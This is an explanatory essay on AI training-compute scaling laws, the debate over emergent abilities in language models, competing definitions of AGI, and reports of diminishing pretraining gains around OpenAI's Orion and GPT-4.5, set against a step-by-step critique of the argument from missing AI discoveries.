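# Compute scaling, new AI capabilities, and what missing breakthroughs say about near-term AGI

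## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree widely about how near it is. Much of the disagreement is about compute (the amount of calculation that goes into a model), because developers have improved their systems largely by training them with more of it, and many forecasts of AGI within a few years assume that this will keep working. A sceptic's forum post, *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, even claims that the whole case for near-term AGI relies on exponentially growing amounts of training data and compute.

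Some critics of those forecasts accept the growth in compute and point to what has not come of it. Their argument has five steps:

1. Training compute has grown by a huge factor.
2. Scaling, which means training with more compute, yields new kinds of capability.
3. Real discoveries should therefore have appeared by now.
4. They have not.
5. So AGI is not near.

Believers in scaling hold step 2. The critic grants it for the sake of argument, then treats the missing discoveries as a reason to reject it.

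Step 4 was a claim about the years 2023 to 2025, and events in 2026 made it false for mathematics. Its best-known form was a question from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asked why language models, with nearly all of human knowledge memorised, had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025), a post on an economics blog, repeated the question that February and reported that Patel had received no good answers. In late November 2026, the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reported that mathematicians had used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September, including the Riemann hypothesis. People still dispute whether anything comparable has happened in other fields, so anyone who makes the argument today has to restrict step 4 to those fields.

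### Compute, loss and logarithmic scales

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the amount used to build a model. Inference compute is the amount the finished model uses to produce answers, and it grows when the model reasons at length or attempts the same problem many times.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Loss is the model's average error on this task. It is calculated by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct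 token and averaging over a large amount of text. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct token. A loss of zero would mean that the model gave every correct token a probability of 100%.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the reasoning behind a rule of thumb for estimating compute. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about six, because it also involves working out corrections, which takes roughly twice as many operations as making the prediction. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore uses around 140 billion operations for each token it writes. If a user lets it write a hundred times as many tokens, inference compute rises roughly a hundredfold, while training compute stays the same.

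Numbers like these are hard to plot on an ordinary axis, so most charts of AI progress use a logarithmic one, on which each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. The distance from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP looks the same as the distance from 10^24 to 10^25, though the second step takes ten times as much added compute. If a score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, progress stays steady only as long as developers keep multiplying the compute.

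Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated on 5 November. At that rate compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown by a factor of about 10,000 over the whole period. A separate Epoch AI summary gives a 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year. Over six years, the low end compounds to about 4,000-fold growth and the high end to about 47,000-fold. The same summary lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at roughly 5×10^26 FLOP. The trend is also older than language models. For AI models of all kinds, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010, mostly from higher spending and to a lesser extent from better hardware.

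Step 1 of the argument therefore holds whichever of these figures is used. It is much less clear how much improvement a 10,000-fold increase should have produced.

### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

The first influential answer came from Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. They trained language models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, and found that loss followed a simple formula of the kind now known as a scaling law. When developers divide their compute well between model size and data, loss L falls with compute C as

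L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. Each further tenfold increase removes about 11% of the remaining loss, so a 10,000-fold increase leaves about 63% of the original. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

Diminishing returns were thus part of the law from the start. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that each doubling of model size or of data lowers the loss by only a few percent. In 2020, people were impressed by the regularity of the trend. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it bending at the upper end of their range, although they pointed out that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero. They also found that improvements generalized within text prediction. Models that got better at predicting their training text improved about equally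 on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, apart from a roughly constant penalty.

Their advice on how to spend extra compute did not last. They recommended putting most of it into larger models: for ten times the compute, a model about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Two years later a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models and came to a different view. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, modelled the loss with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

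L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the error that even a perfect predictor would have. Many sentences have several reasonable continuations, and no amount of compute will make it possible to predict with certainty which one a particular writer chose. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from its limited training data. The published fit had E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

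Because size and data have separate terms, enlarging the model does not reduce the error that comes from too little data. According to the 2022 results, the best policy was to grow both at about the same rate, so that ten times the compute would be used to train a model roughly 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. They traced the 2020 error partly to the small size of most of the models in that study and partly to the training schedule, which Kaplan's team had held fixed whatever the length of the run, making shorter runs look worse than they needed to.

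The published Chinchilla formula was also flawed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published plot and refitted the curve. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed values added further error. The faulty fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The corrected fit is consistent with 20 and raises the estimated irreducible loss to about 1.82.

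With the corrected values, the formula gives a loss of about 1.97 for a model of Chinchilla's size and data, of which 1.82 is the floor. Ten times the compute, as in the earlier example, lowers the loss to about 1.92 if it is divided evenly between model size and data. The total falls by less than 3%, compared with 11% under the 2020 law, but the part above the floor falls by a third. We can't tell from either formula which of these numbers better reflects what the model can newly do, because neither has a term for spelling, programming or proving theorems.

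Neither law still serves as a guide to what the best models can do. Developers stopped aiming for the Chinchilla ratio because it minimises only the cost of training, and a company with millions of users also pays for inference every time somebody asks a question. A smaller model trained for longer than the ratio recommends can be cheaper over its lifetime. AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reported that models were getting smaller as a result, while their training got longer. Other researchers have moved to more flexible curves. *Scaling*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes a "broken" scaling law of 2023 that joins several power-law segments and can therefore follow plateaus and sharp turns.

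A bigger change came with reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Their gains come from further training after pretraining and from inference compute, and neither formula covers those. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024. Since then, Epoch AI reports, the top score on its Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A forecaster who extrapolates only from pretraining loss therefore leaves out much of the recent progress. The main reason to trust the scaling laws is that they fit past experiments well, since there is no agreed theory behind them. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is unclear why loss should follow a power law at all.

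### Three meanings of "new kind of capability"

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI scaling myths* directly challenges step 2. It argues that loss follows a regular curve but the arrival of new abilities follows no known law, so the fact that scale has produced them before doesn't guarantee that it will continue to. To judge this challenge, we need to know what would count as a new kind of capability, a phrase people use for at least three things.

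It can mean that a task goes from failing to working. CeSIA gives the example of Parti, an image generator that its developers built at several sizes with the same architecture. For an identical prompt the small versions produced garbled lettering, and somewhere between 3 billion and 20 billion parameters the model became able to spell. (Researchers dispute how sudden such changes really are.)

It can also mean a skill that training did not target. The same chapter gives the example of programming, which earlier language models picked up while learning to predict text in general. Chinchilla's training mix drew 4% of its text from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so models of that generation had seen plenty of programs even though nobody had set programming as the goal. Developers now train on coding tasks deliberately, so a high coding score in 2026 is not evidence of an untargeted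 skill.

Finally, it can mean a result that no human had. The most famous example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November 2026 after working with the company's model Claude. He released it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and independent groups confirmed it within a day. However, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a rival proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months earlier, and that they were still working through his 900-page draft. If his proof holds up, a human had one first, though other mathematicians had not yet verified it.

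Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. An image model that learns to spell has improved at what its training rewarded, producing pictures like those in its data, but it has discovered nothing new to people. A language model that learns to program without anyone aiming for it shows unexpected breadth, but millions of people could already write such programs. A new theorem may come from a system that its developers trained intensively on mathematics, in which case it shows depth in one field and is little evidence of breadth. The result may also depend a good deal on inference compute, since a system that nearly always fails at a problem can still solve it once in many thousands of attempts, and one success is enough if a reliable checker can identify it.

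This leaves a gap between steps 2 and 3. Until 2026, the evidence that scaling brings new capabilities was mostly that models began to succeed at tasks they had previously failed and gained skills nobody had aimed for. The prediction in step 3 is about results new to humanity, so the critic needs an extra premise. Patel's question suggests one: a moderately intelligent person who had memorised as much as these models would notice connections that others had missed. This premise is plausible and gave the argument much of its appeal, but it relies on an analogy with people, in whom extensive knowledge and the habit of noticing things tend to go together. Nothing in the scaling laws implies that they must go together in a language model.

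The case for near-term AGI has the same gap, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not establish that the system behind it is broadly capable. Understanding AI raises the possibility that such ability does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Two definitions of AGI

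How much the missing discoveries count against AGI depends on the definition of AGI. Shane Legg, who helped popularise the term, distinguishes two levels in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, a December 2025 Google DeepMind podcast interview. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Full AGI can achieve everything that human cognition can, including exceptional feats such as developing new theories in physics or composing great symphonies.

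Legg also proposes a test for the minimal level. Examiners first give the system a large set of tasks on which they know how people typically perform, and a single failure disqualifies it. If it passes, a team that is allowed to examine its internals spends a month or two looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. If they find none, Legg would call it AGI for most practical purposes. The systems of late 2025 did not meet this standard. Legg mentioned that they had trouble learning new skills over an extended period and counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram.

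Most people never make a scientific discovery, and Legg remarks that the typical person is no Einstein. A system could therefore reach minimal AGI without discovering anything, so the absence of discoveries up to 2025 was little evidence against minimal AGI being near, though it was relevant to full AGI. The mathematical results of 2026 are likewise relevant to full AGI but little evidence that minimal AGI is near, since a system that proves theorems but cannot learn a new job over several months still fails the minimal test.

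Legg's view of how to get there also weakens step 5. He does not expect larger models and more data alone to be enough, and thinks continual learning, for instance, may need a new kind of memory. CeSIA calls this kind of view the weak scaling hypothesis, which says that scale remains the main driver of progress but particular bottlenecks need design changes. The strong hypothesis says that scaling up existing designs will be enough. If compute alone had failed to produce discoveries, that would have been evidence against the strong hypothesis, but a believer in the weak one could have replied that the necessary design changes were still to come.

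The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May of that year, uses a much more demanding definition. For the survey's main question, AGI had to be a commercially available system. In every primarily non-physical occupation, it had to outperform a 90th-percentile human professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote words the standard differently and sets it higher still, requiring the system to outperform "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

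Research is a largely non-physical occupation in many fields, and researchers are paid to produce new results. Under this definition, missing discoveries do count against AGI, field by field, because a system that could do the work of a strong theoretical physicist or historian should be producing new physics and new history. The cost limit also rules out a single spectacular proof that took an enormous amount of inference compute. The two definitions come with very different dates. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* gives Legg's estimate in its title, while the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100.

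## 2020 to 2024: abilities that appeared with scale, and whether they were sudden

Much of the early support for step 2 of the argument, that scaling yields new kinds of capability, came from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI announced in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, roughly ten times as many as any earlier model of the same general design. At the time, researchers usually prepared a language model for a particular task by training it further on thousands of examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested whether GPT-3 could perform such tasks without that extra training.

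Brown and colleagues called the method few-shot learning. A tester writes worked examples of a task into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, then adds a new case and lets the model continue the text. The model's parameters stay fixed, so anything it learns from the examples is lost when a new prompt begins. In one test, GPT-3 had to recover ordinary words from strings such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It succeeded about two thirds of the time with examples in the prompt and about 8% with only an instruction. Such strings are unlikely to be common on the web, so the model had probably learned the task from the prompt, though the researchers couldn't confirm it.

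Larger models also gained more from examples in the prompt. Across 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than scores without examples. OpenAI had hoped for this, but it trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token, so few-shot learning is a fair example of a skill that OpenAI did not directly train for.

Most scores rose fairly smoothly with model size, but arithmetic scores jumped. The full GPT-3 solved 80% of three-digit additions, while the next largest version, with 13 billion parameters, solved fewer than 10%. A search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 test problems, so memorisation doesn't explain the result. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model was attempting the calculation.

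### The scaling hypothesis

The writer Gwern drew a much larger conclusion from GPT-3 in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay from the months after the model was announced. The essay is an early statement of the strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that larger networks will develop more sophisticated behaviour because that is the easiest way to do well on large amounts of varied data. Gwern attributed the weak version to DeepMind, saying the company expected to find the right algorithms for AGI piece by piece.

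The argument for the strong version is about which errors remain as the loss falls. Gwern measures loss in bits per character, using base-2 logarithms and counting characters instead of tokens. Random guessing has a loss of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter and space occurs lowers it to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. Gwern estimates that people reach about 0.7.

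Each improvement after that is tiny. If a story says that Janelle ate some ice cream because "he" likes sweet things, any reader notices the mistake, but always getting such pronouns right, rather than guessing, would lower a model's average loss by less than 0.02 bits. Keeping track of who is alive or what happens to ice cream in a freezer would lower it even less. Gwern concluded that the last fractions of a bit need the most intelligence, since a model can gain them only by getting the hard cases right.

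Under the scaling laws, ten times the compute may lower the total loss by only a few percent, but this argument suggests that those few percent could include a good deal of reasoning. It does not show that a network will learn to do that reasoning, and Gwern had doubts about this too. Learning it might take more text than exists, or the model might use its capacity to absorb more facts instead.

Gwern also suggested why an ability might arrive abruptly. A network can predict sums for a while by memorising them, which is easier to learn than a general method of addition. Once the data contains enough different sums, the general method becomes simpler than the memorised list, and the network may switch to it. As for what the next, larger model would be able to do, Gwern wrote "I don't know" and knew of nobody who did.

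The forum post *larger language models may disappoint you*, a reply to more optimistic arguments about GPT-3, predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but this would achieve little. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against that forecast for language models in general, but weaker evidence against it for pretraining alone, because the 2026 models had also had a great deal of other training.

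### The case for emergent abilities

Two years after GPT-3, researchers had enough models of different sizes to compare how abilities changed with scale. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities from earlier work. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the trend in the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a chart, the score stays close to the level of random guessing over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rises well above it.

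Arithmetic was the standard example. On a set of three-digit additions and subtractions and two-digit multiplications, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, the amount used to train the 13-billion-parameter version. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP and 68 billion parameters. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from history to law, followed the same pattern. Models trained with around 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5×10^23 FLOP did much better. The largest known training run today uses over a thousand times as much compute as those larger models did.

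Some techniques also began to help only once models were large enough. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model for intermediate steps before its final answer, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with at least about 10^23 FLOP. Training models to follow written instructions made the smaller ones worse at new tasks and the largest ones better.

Wei and colleagues put the threshold for three-digit arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, the size at which scores first rose above zero. In the GPT-3 results they cite, from Brown and colleagues, the model of that size got fewer than one in ten problems right, too few to be useful. The 175-billion-parameter model got 80% right. OpenAI had tested no size between those two, so the results can't show whether accuracy rose steeply or gradually.

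The scale at which an ability appeared also varied between models. On 14 tasks, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion both performed at about chance level, while a version of Google's later model PaLM with only 62 billion parameters did better than chance. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and design differences as possible reasons. They also note that researchers had since gotten models to follow instructions at much smaller sizes than the first models that could. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP therefore describes what one family of models needed with one training method.

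The case most relevant to missing discoveries is Word in Context, a test on which GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example in the prompt. Brown and colleagues thought that its architecture or training objective might be to blame, and suggested training a model that could read text in both directions. Chinchilla also failed. Then Google trained PaLM with 540 billion parameters and 2.5×10^24 FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute, and it beat chance without the proposed change. People had mistaken a failure at one scale for a limit of the method. More compute may not fix every failure, however. Wei and colleagues list dozens of tasks on which even the largest models of 2022 did no better than chance, and say that some abilities may never emerge.

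*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) calls it paradoxical that developers can predict a model's loss on a broad range of text but not its specific abilities or outputs. According to the paper, predictable overall improvement encourages companies to build larger models, even though the unpredictable abilities make it hard for them to know what they will be releasing.

### The objection to all-or-nothing scoring

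Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that models improve gradually as they get larger, and that the jumps came mostly from harsh marking of their answers, which made the improvement look sudden. The researchers did not dispute that larger models can do things smaller ones can't.

Their explanation needs only a little mathematics. Suppose the loss per token on some task falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p that the model gets a single token right is then e^(−loss), which rises smoothly too. Now suppose that the answer is n tokens long and the marker gives credit only if every token is correct. If errors are independent of each other,

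accuracy ≈ p^n

With an answer ten tokens long, the numbers are as follows.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

A model that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy per token still fails nine times out of ten under all-or-nothing marking. The much smaller step from 80% to 95% takes it from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. With partial credit, shown in the right-hand column, the largest gain comes first. A small test can also hide an ability. A model with a 0.1% success rate will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, so it appears to have no ability at all.

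The formula is only an approximation because errors in real answers are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. They checked it on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When only perfect answers counted, scores on longer answers showed the familiar jump. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, performance improved steadily with model size. Testing on many more questions showed that even the smallest models gave perfect answers more often than chance.

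A similar effect can occur in multiple-choice tests, even though they don't require long answers. Under the usual scoring, a model gets a point if it assigns its highest probability to the correct option. If a question has two options and the model's probability for the correct one rises from 49% to 51%, its answer goes from wrong to right, although the model has barely changed.

To see how common the problem was, Schaeffer and colleagues examined BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks from hundreds of researchers. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring methods, exact match with the right answer or standard multiple-choice grading. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. They also created jumps where nobody had reported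 any by applying harsh scoring to networks that process images.

This is good evidence that the way a test is marked can produce a jump, and that it did in the arithmetic tests. The 92% figure is weaker evidence about the other cases, because many tests use exact answers or multiple choice, so many jumps would appear on them whatever the cause. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, went further and headed a section of its article on the finding "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The formula alone doesn't support that claim. It explains a jump after the fact, but to predict one with it, a forecaster would need to know how accurate a future model will be on each part of the task. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist, told Quanta Magazine for *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the work does not explain how to predict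 when a score will rise abruptly, or on which measure, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, noticing that on six emergent tasks the loss on the correct answers was already falling in models too small to score above chance. They considered this an incomplete explanation of the jumps, partly because it did not help predict where they would occur.

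### Jumps that matter even if their cause is smooth

Jason Wei gave a simpler reply in the same article, which was that only the right answer matters for an ability like arithmetic. An accountant can't use a total with nine correct digits out of ten.

The same formula gives a stronger effect on longer tasks. If a task has 100 steps and all of them have to be right, a model with 95% accuracy per step finishes it about 0.6% of the time. At 99% it succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Real work is more forgiving, since a person or a model can often notice a mistake and go back. Still, someone who counted only finished tasks would see almost no success for a long time and then a rapid rise, even though accuracy per step had improved steadily.

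That makes the lack of discoveries weaker evidence about how close AI systems are to making them. If a discovery requires many things to go right in sequence, systems that have made none could be far from making one or quite close. Partial results could help tell the two apart, if someone measures them.

### Thresholds in the loss

Other researchers have looked for jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. They kept the training text and basic architecture the same and tested the models on 12 sets of tasks in English and Chinese. Models with the same pretraining loss had about the same test scores, even if one was small and trained on a lot of text and the other was large and trained on less.

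On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, two broad exams and two collections of mathematical word problems, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Scores then climbed gradually, with no sudden jump. But a researcher who had only models with a loss above 2.2 could not have predicted the climb by extrapolation, because their scores on these four sets showed no trend.

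Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed flat and then rose. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved before the threshold but got no better than 0.75. A model that knows nothing scores 0.75 if it gives each of four options a probability of 25%, and it scores worse if it confidently picks wrong answers. The early improvement may therefore mean only that the models were getting less confident in their guesses, in which case it doesn't support the metric objection. The smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA's Brier scores could have a similar explanation, at least in part.

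It is less clear what the models acquired at the threshold. They may have learned only how to answer multiple-choice questions. But Du and colleagues note that scores rose from the beginning on a reading-comprehension test with a similar format, and they suspect that the difficulty of the questions made the difference. The loss value of 2.2 applies only to their experiment, since loss depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer divides it. They tried the continuous measures only on the two exams, and they say there is no guarantee of further thresholds at larger scales.

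### The role of chance

A chart of ability against scale usually shows one model at each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers.

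At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that hadn't, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, so anyone who trained only one model at each size could, by chance, see a sudden jump from failure to success. On a related counting task, one seed produced an abrupt jump as models grew and another produced nearly a straight line, with the same data and settings.

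These results partly support both sides of the dispute. The jump in an individual model was real, because the two groups remained separate under a continuous measure based on loss. The overall change was gradual, because it consisted of a rising probability of success. Models below a certain depth or width never succeeded with any seed, but this minimum was well below the size at which most runs worked.

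Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They replaced part of the final layers with random values and trained the models further on news text mixed with exam questions, 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs of the model with half a billion parameters fell into two groups. One group scored near zero because it did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The model with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 25% or higher in every run. So the successful runs had mostly recovered the ability to give a valid answer, rather than the knowledge the exam is meant to test.

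*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found the same randomness without that shortcut. It examined the Pythia models, a public family of language models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes. Abilities appeared abruptly and at unpredictable points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns that a task depends on, meaning which earlier tokens to use when predicting the next one. The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, less than a four-hundredth of GPT-3's size, so it's uncertain how much of this holds for the largest models today. If it does hold, what a new model can do when it is barely large enough for a task depends partly on chance.

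### Predicting a particular ability

This matters to forecasters because abilities often don't improve along a simple curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly with pretraining loss, in a straight line after a simple mathematical transformation. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no visible trend.

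The curves also depended on choices that seem unimportant. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers measure their loss on a separate collection. Lourie and colleagues found that measuring loss on computer code instead of web text could reverse which training collection appeared better for a given task. They also compared two research groups' results on ten tasks that both had used. On a test of common sense, scores went up and down with scale in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. On a reading test, scores showed no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

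The 39% figure comes from one study's models and tasks, and it reflects the methods of the time. Lourie and colleagues think prediction might improve, just as training neural networks was difficult at first and later became routine. Du and colleagues mention that the study that supplied the 46 tasks had fitted a power law to the error averaged over many tasks. Both results can hold because irregularities in individual tasks can cancel out in an average.

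By 2026, researchers had better methods for forecasting model scores, but the forecasts were still not reliable. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows a simple power law when one team trains a series of models under controlled conditions, but the trend frequently breaks across models that different developers trained in different ways. One reason is that post-training can bring out latent abilities, so two models with similar compute can differ widely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes replacing the fixed formula with a neural network that forecasts scores from richer information, and says that reliable prediction on individual tasks is still a challenge. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a book-length overview from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

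### What "reliably" can mean

Much of the argument from missing breakthroughs depends on the idea that more compute reliably produces new abilities. Pretraining loss does fall reliably as compute grows, and average performance across many tasks is fairly predictable. Individual abilities have been much less predictable. Larger models have repeatedly done things that smaller ones could not, but researchers often couldn't say beforehand which abilities would appear or how much compute they would take.

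Step 2 is therefore true as a summary of what happened between 2020 and 2024, but it doesn't provide a timetable. Step 3, the claim that real discoveries should have appeared by now, depends on one. No one had a curve for discoveries, so there was no predicted date for them. Forecasters who expect AGI soon have the same problem. They can extend the line for loss, but they need other evidence to predict what a system with that loss will be able to do.

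## 2024 to 2025: larger pretraining runs and smaller visible gains

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, then tried to make a similar advance with a still larger pretraining run for a model known internally as Orion. By late 2024, journalists were reporting that Orion improved on GPT-4 by less than OpenAI had hoped.

### The reports about Orion

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's Orion model improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it did not always beat its predecessor at programming, according to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*. Reuters and Bloomberg published similar stories within days. In the Reuters story, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, Hu and Tong (2024) reported that researchers at several major laboratories had met delays and disappointing results while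 trying to outdo GPT-4. The Bloomberg story, reprinted by NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, added that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's timetable for Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped.

Almost all of this reporting relied on unnamed sources. Three newsrooms reported much the same thing, which is better evidence than a single report, though some of their sources may have overlapped. OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters.

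Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival company, told Hu and Tong on the record that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His new company was working on an alternative, so he also had a commercial reason to say so. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was less pessimistic. He called the scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing, though he wasn't certain they would (from the Bloomberg story, quoted in Willison (2024)).

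The scaling laws would have predicted a smaller improvement from GPT-4 to Orion than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which makes the disappointment over Orion look less surprising. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI staff told reporters that Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training. The full run therefore used four times the compute Orion had needed to match GPT-4, while GPT-4 had used roughly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of four is only about a third of a factor of 70. The real gap between Orion and GPT-4 was probably somewhat larger than fourfold, because a partly trained model tends to score worse than a finished one that used the same compute.

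### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) described it as the company's largest and best model for chat, and "a step forward in scaling up pre-training and post-training". OpenAI claimed that the model knew more, conversed more naturally and invented fewer facts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that it was not a reasoning model and "won't crush benchmarks".

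Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported that GPT-4.5 beat OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o by a wide margin on general knowledge questions, but only slightly on problems posed in different languages. Many early users found it weaker in mathematics, coding and logic than reasoning models already on sale. It also cost 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the release "a nothing burger". OpenAI's technical paper included the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", which the company deleted within hours.

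Two former OpenAI employees, again anonymous, told Kahn that the company had meant Orion to be GPT-5 and chose a more modest name when the expected leap did not appear. Their account is consistent with Altman's announcement earlier that month that GPT-4.5 would be OpenAI's last model without chain-of-thought reasoning.

GPT-4.5 is probably the best public test of what more pretraining does on its own, because it had no reasoning training. The test is imperfect, since OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* also mentions new supervision techniques, and OpenAI did not say how large the model was. GPT-4.5 improved most in general knowledge, which is consistent with Gwern's worry in 2020 that a larger network might use its extra capacity to absorb more facts instead of learning to reason.

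GPT-4.5 might also have been a better foundation for later models than it looked. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, also from DeepLearning.AI, notes that OpenAI hinted at using it as the basis for a later reasoning model. After the first reports about Orion, Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* had argued more generally that pretraining is only one part of how companies develop a model.

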